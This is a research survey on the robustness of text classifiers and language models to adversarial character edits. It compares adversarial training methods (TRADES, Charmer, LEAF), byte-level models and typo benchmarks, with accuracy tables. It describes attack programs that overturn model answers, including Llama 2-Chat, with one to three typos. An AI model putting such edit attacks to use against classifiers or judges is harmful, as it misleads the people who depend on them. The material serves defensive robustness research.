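*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* lists three obstacles to using transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. Their tokenizers turn small edits into abrupt changes of input, their standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they do badly on some tasks when they process text one character at a time. The character-based language models of Neitemeier and colleagues show that the third obstacle has since shrunk, but the other two remain. Random deletion works with any network, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. Training a large character-based model on texts with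 half to three quarters of their letters missing would show how much standard accuracy classifiers lose in exchange for a guarantee against one or two edits.

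## Adversarial training and newer language models

A classifier can also take the raw text as input and learn to handle misspellings. This avoids any loss from encoding, so better training could in principle recover all the missing accuracy except the part that conflicting pairs make unavoidable.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning.

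1. Take a batch of labelled texts.
2. Attack the current classifier to find the permitted edit that does the most harm to each text.
3. Adjust the classifier so that it does better on the altered texts.
4. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted classifier.

Suppose the classifier mislabels "A charming film" when the attacker changes "charming" to "charing". Training on that misspelling corrects the error, so the attacker has to look for another one, perhaps "chrming". A fixed set of misspelt examples doesn't change in this way, so the classifier learns little more from it after labelling the examples correctly.

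As a formula, training looks for the network settings θ that make the average worst-case error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ measures how wrong an output is. B(x) is usually too large to search completely, so training uses an attack program to approximate the maximum. Training can't fix weaknesses that the program misses, which is why the adversarially trained network in the 2019 interval experiment did so badly when the experimenters tried every permitted text.

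TRADES, the robust training method mentioned earlier for images, uses two terms instead of one:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is the error on the unaltered text. In the second, D measures how much an edit can change the output. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to standard accuracy.

### Training BERT against Charmer

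In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used TRADES to train BERT on SST-2 film reviews against Charmer, which could make one character edit anywhere in the text. They also trained it against TextGrad, which replaces whole words. Each figure for the trained models is an average over five training runs. The attack accuracies in the table were calculated from the reported success rates.

| Training | Standard accuracy | One-character attack, success | One-character attack, accuracy | Word attack, success | Word attack, accuracy |
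|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 33.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% |
| Against Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 69.5% | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 26.4% | 71.4% | 23.2% |

Training against Charmer lowered standard accuracy by 5.2 points and raised accuracy under a one-character attack by 36.2 points. By the break-even formula, this training gives higher overall accuracy than ordinary training once attackers alter about 13% of the reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that it "minimally affects clean accuracy", which understates a five-point loss.

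However, the attacks may not account for all of the loss. The figures in the first row match those of a ready-made BERT attacked elsewhere in the article, whereas the article's own models were trained for only one pass through the data. Standard accuracy was still rising during that pass, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The task itself can hardly explain a loss of five points, because changing one character very rarely turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

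The 69.5% is an upper bound on robust accuracy because Charmer tries edits at only a few positions in each round and may miss harmful ones. Charmer also supplied both the training examples and the test. Checking every text one edit away from a review is feasible, at about 12,000 texts per review, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for the ready-made BERT. The same search on the trained model would show how many harmful edits Charmer misses there.

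Training against word replacements raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 points, from 64.02% to 67.34%. This is only weak evidence that such training makes a model more vulnerable to typos, since the article gives a spread of ±4.87 points for the second figure. The drop in standard accuracy, 11.5 points, is much clearer. It probably occurs because many word replacements change a sentence's meaning, so the model learns to give the old label to text that should have a new one. In these runs, standard accuracy rose for about 400 training steps and then fell, whereas it kept rising in the runs against Charmer.

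In 2019, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one edit by only about one percentage point. The two experiments used different attacks and training objectives, so it's unclear which change explains the difference in results.

Training on a fixed set of attacked examples still seems to help only a little. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares two models that choose an answer from a list of options, one given extra training on texts with character noise and a control given the same number of extra examples without it. The noise training lowered the success rate of character attacks by 5.8 points and that of attacks with unusual Unicode characters by 3.7. Standard accuracy changed by −0.7 points, with a margin from −3.0 to +1.6, so there was no clear loss of accuracy. The same approach worked far better against sentences planted in the text to name a wrong option. A model trained on one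 kind of planted sentence also resisted the others, probably because planted sentences resemble each other more than misspellings do.

### LEAF: faster training for CLIP

Charmer is slow to use in adversarial training because it tries more than a thousand texts for each edit. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Abad Rocamora and colleagues presented a faster method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). They used it in the CLIP experiment described earlier, in which forbidding edits that create new English words prevented most of the accuracy loss on photographs.

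LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions in a caption and keeps the position where this disturbs the output most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that disturbs the output most. It therefore tests 100 altered texts per caption, whatever the caption's length, and can process many captions at once. Attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for the full version of Charmer. A small CLIP model trained for one pass had almost the same accuracy under attack with either method (59.8% and 60.2%).

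The training target differs from BERT's. If f₀ is the original text part of CLIP and f_θ the new one, LEAF minimises

$$\sum_i\max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)}\lVert f_0(x_i)-f_\theta(\tilde x)\rVert^2$$

The new model learns to give a misspelt caption the same embedding that the old model gave the correctly spelt version. This training requires no labels, and programs that already use CLIP can switch to the new text encoder without retraining.

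CLIP can also sort news items by topic without specific training for that task. The next table shows the results of replacing only CLIP's text encoder, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did. The attack was Charmer with one edit, which could create new words even though training had excluded such edits.

| CLIP version | News, standard | News, under attack | Photographs, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
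| ViT-L/14 | 74.4% → 73.9% | 44.7% → 60.1% | 76.4% → 73.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 71.1% → 71.1% | 37.6% → 50.2% | 77.2% → 77.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 67.3% → 67.3% | 35.8% → 47.4% | 77.8% → 76.3% |

On news, accuracy under attack rose by 12 to 15 points, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most half a point. No other defence in this report gained as much against edits anywhere in a text while losing so little accuracy on unaltered text. But these models start far below the 89.5% that an ordinary network reached on the same task in the interval experiment, so the result doesn't show that a more accurate classifier could become robust without losing accuracy.

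The loss in accuracy is larger for photographs, up to three points. Their captions are phrases such as "a photo of a crane", where a single word decides the answer. A news item contains many clues to its topic, so making similar spellings harder to tell apart should do less harm.

CLIP can also lose more accuracy when it searches for the picture that matches a caption. With ViT-g/14, the right picture came first for 60.6% of unaltered captions before robust training and 56.0% after. Under a one-character attack, robust training raised the share from 47.9% to 52.3%, a gain slightly smaller than the loss on unaltered captions. Under two edits, it raised the share from 37.5% to 48.7%. The robust version in this test also had a retrained image encoder, so the loss isn't all due to LEAF.

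Random typos were surprisingly useful in this experiment. Training with one random edit per caption raised accuracy on attacked news by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the full search. In 2019, training BERT on random typos had not improved its accuracy against adversarially chosen ones. The training target may explain the difference. LEAF's target contains everything that CLIP had extracted from the correctly spelt caption, so, like a spelling corrector's target, it gives the model more information than a single label per text.

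LEAF also helped against more edits than the single one used in training. In tests with up to five edits, the LEAF-trained model was the most accurate at every distance, while the undefended models' accuracy was close to zero at four or more edits.

### What reading bytes changes

A byte-level language model processes text as bytes, one for each unaccented English letter. It therefore receives every letter of the misspelling "doctro", which a subword tokenizer would break into unfamiliar pieces.

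*When Is Noise Response Universal?* describes this effect as an amplification of the original error and finds that it was several-fold for every tokenizer tested. It was largest for SentencePiece and smallest for byte-level byte-pair encoding. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly found that tokenizers with whole words in their vocabulary tend to be more vulnerable, while those with smaller pieces split the correct and misspelt forms of a word more consistently.

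However, reading bytes doesn't reduce the attacker's choices, because every misspelling still reaches the model as a different input, as it does with character-level input. Many subword tokenizers also keep every difference, so a byte-level model is no worse than those in this respect. But some versions of BERT lowercase the text first, which makes "film", "Film" and "FILM" identical. A byte-level model has to learn from examples that they mean the same thing.

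Using bytes therefore makes it easier for a model to learn that two spellings are related. This should help on average, but an attacker needs only one spelling that the model has failed to connect to the original word.

### From ByT5 to the Byte Latent Transformer

*ByT5* (2021) is an early large-scale test of the idea. It compares a byte-level model with mT5, a subword model of the same size, on XNLI, a multilingual inference task. The table gives accuracy for the 1.23-billion-parameter versions. Neither model saw noisy text while learning the task.

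| Change to the text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| 10% of characters dropped | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| All capitals | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Random capitals | 61.9% | 73.8% |

ByT5, which reads bytes, was 1.4 points less accurate than its subword counterpart on clean text but 5.5 points more accurate when characters were missing. It was also 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at classifying XNLI texts, because a text has many more bytes than subword tokens. The smallest ByT5 was more accurate than its subword counterpart on XNLI, so reading bytes didn't always reduce accuracy on clean text, even in 2021.

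Later models save time by grouping bytes. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, then processes the groups with a large network. The paper introducing it compares an 8-billion-parameter version with two subword models of the same size on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test.

| Text | Llama 3 design, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | Byte Latent Transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
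|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Repeated characters | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| **Average of the altered texts** | **56.9%** | **64.3%** | **65.1%** |

(The article prints 64.3% as the last average, but its five figures average 65.1%, which also fits the advantage of eight points mentioned in its text.)

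Reading bytes helped about as much on noisy text as training a subword model on sixteen times as much data, and neither lowered standard accuracy. But dropping one character in ten lowered the byte-level model's score by more than 22 points. The same model answered 99.9% of questions about how words are spelled, so being able to spell a word evidently doesn't ensure that a model will recognise it when a letter is missing.

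The gains can also come from changes to the text that have little to do with typos. H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, averaged 40.9% on altered HellaSwag texts at its larger size, compared with 32.3% for a subword model trained on the same data. About four fifths of that advantage comes from the two tests with unusual capitals. With missing characters, H-Net scored 34.7% and the subword model 30.7%, where guessing would score 25%. The altered texts were not chosen to fool the model, although the paper calls them adversarial.

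It also reports a "robustness score", which can mislead. At the smaller size, a simple byte-level model called LlamaByte scored 36.9 and the subword model 20.2, although both got about 31% of the altered questions right. Judging by these numbers, the score seems to measure the share of a model's accuracy above guessing that survives the noise. If so, LlamaByte scored higher because its accuracy on unaltered text was lower, at 40.5% compared with 54.5% for the subword model.

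H-Net's successors have so far improved only slightly on its accuracy on altered texts. At 1.3 billion parameters, *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) raises the average from 30.8% to 31.6%, and accuracy on texts with dropped characters from 28.2% to 28.7%. Its version of the original H-Net does much worse than the one in the earlier article, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

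Researchers disagree about whether byte-level models have caught up with subword models on clean text. The Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1% on seven tests, and the subword model it was compared with averaged 60.0%. But *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) says that byte-level models "consistently struggle to match" subword models. That is true at least of simple designs such as LlamaByte. The byte-level models that perform best group their bytes, which is part of what a tokenizer does.

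Converting an existing subword model to bytes takes less training than building a byte-level model from scratch, but it loses some accuracy. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level models to imitate Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, using 125 billion bytes of text, a small amount by current standards. Across eight tests, the Llama version was on average 2.9 points less accurate than the original, and the Qwen version 2.2 points. Llama lost 1.3 points in the first stage, when the model read bytes but still produced ordinary tokens, and the rest when it also had to write bytes. A classifier only has to read, so the 1.3-point loss may be more relevant.

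### Language models and random typos

Large language models lose little accuracy on many classification tasks when typos are random and moderately frequent. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 10% left the accuracy of Qwen models on XNLI almost unchanged. OLMo models, trained mainly on English, lost less than ten points even at the highest rate. Losses were larger on other tasks. Qwen's score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from over 50 to about 45 at a rate of 10%, and its accuracy on mathematical problems fell from about 40% to about 27% at a rate of 70%. Larger models were generally more accurate, but typos also reduced their accuracy.

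*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports similarly small losses for Jev 1.13, a version of the decision model mentioned earlier. Typos and mixed noise in 10% to 20% of the words lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. A second model, Laya, which had been trained further on clean examples of the task, was 1.2 points more accurate than Jev on clean English text but 2.7 points less accurate under the heaviest noise. The extra training had improved accuracy on clean text without a matching gain on misspelt text.

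Even a small drop in accuracy can undermine a system that relies on the model's confidence. The same experiment used a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept, meant to guarantee 95% accuracy. A threshold chosen on clean text achieved that accuracy on new clean text but not on noisy text.

Accuracy on clean text doesn't predict how well a model will handle typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests from one dataset (71.8%), but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of the same size. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, converting the requests to lower case made no difference, and removing punctuation made almost none.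 Typos did the most harm, and the amount varied widely between models.

### Language models and chosen typos

The losses are larger when an attacker chooses the typos. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests models that judge which of two long answers people would prefer. An attack program made character edits that changed the decision of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, in 25% of cases. The same altered texts lowered the performance of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, by roughly 10%. The program had never queried GPT-4o, so a direct attack would probably do more damage.

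Abad Rocamora and colleagues directly attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model from 2023, with a fast version of Charmer.

| Task | Correct answers overturned | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.5% | 2.55 |
| Questions and possible answers (QNLI) | 93.5% | 2.40 |
| Inference (RTE) | 97.1% | 1.68 |

Accuracy under attack is therefore below 7% on all three tasks, regardless of the model's standard accuracy. The same version of Charmer overturned all of BERT's correct answers on SST-2 with 1.74 edits on average. Llama 2 has about sixty times as many parameters, but attacking it took less than one extra edit on average. The search was also less thorough for Llama 2, because running the model took a lot of computation and the program first narrowed the choice to a few important tokens.

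A search found no comparable attack on a newer general-purpose language model, so nobody seems to have published a worst-case figure for any model in wide use in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Jev, which lost about two points or less under random typos, while Lan and colleagues' attack on it succeeded 73.5% of the time on film reviews. The tasks and the kinds of edit differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

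Sperduti and Moreo observe that researchers have proposed few new defences against misspellings since large language models appeared, and suspect that the cost of experiments is the reason. Cost does not always justify the lack of attacks, however. The noise experiment with Jev took 19,000 calls and cost 31 US cents. At that price, one round of Charmer on 1,000 SST-2 reviews would cost about 22 dollars. The largest models are far more expensive to query, and some don't return the scores that Charmer needs.

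### Whether larger models reduce the trade-off

More data has clearly reduced the average harm from random noise, as the two Llama models show. The evidence that scale helps against chosen edits is much weaker. In the LEAF experiment, one edit overturned 40% of correct news classifications by the smallest undefended version of CLIP in the table and 47% by each of the two larger ones. The smallest version also became the most robust after training. (These versions had different training data, so size may not be the reason.)

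*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a different attack, GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model fail. Larger classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, and on one task size made no difference. But with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust.

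If that also holds for typos, scale could reduce the trade-off by making adversarial training more effective for the same loss of standard accuracy. The best results so far, with BERT and CLIP, come from models that are small by current standards, trained against single edits. To test this directly, researchers could train several sizes of one language model against character edits, then report each model's standard accuracy and its accuracy under a fresh attack.
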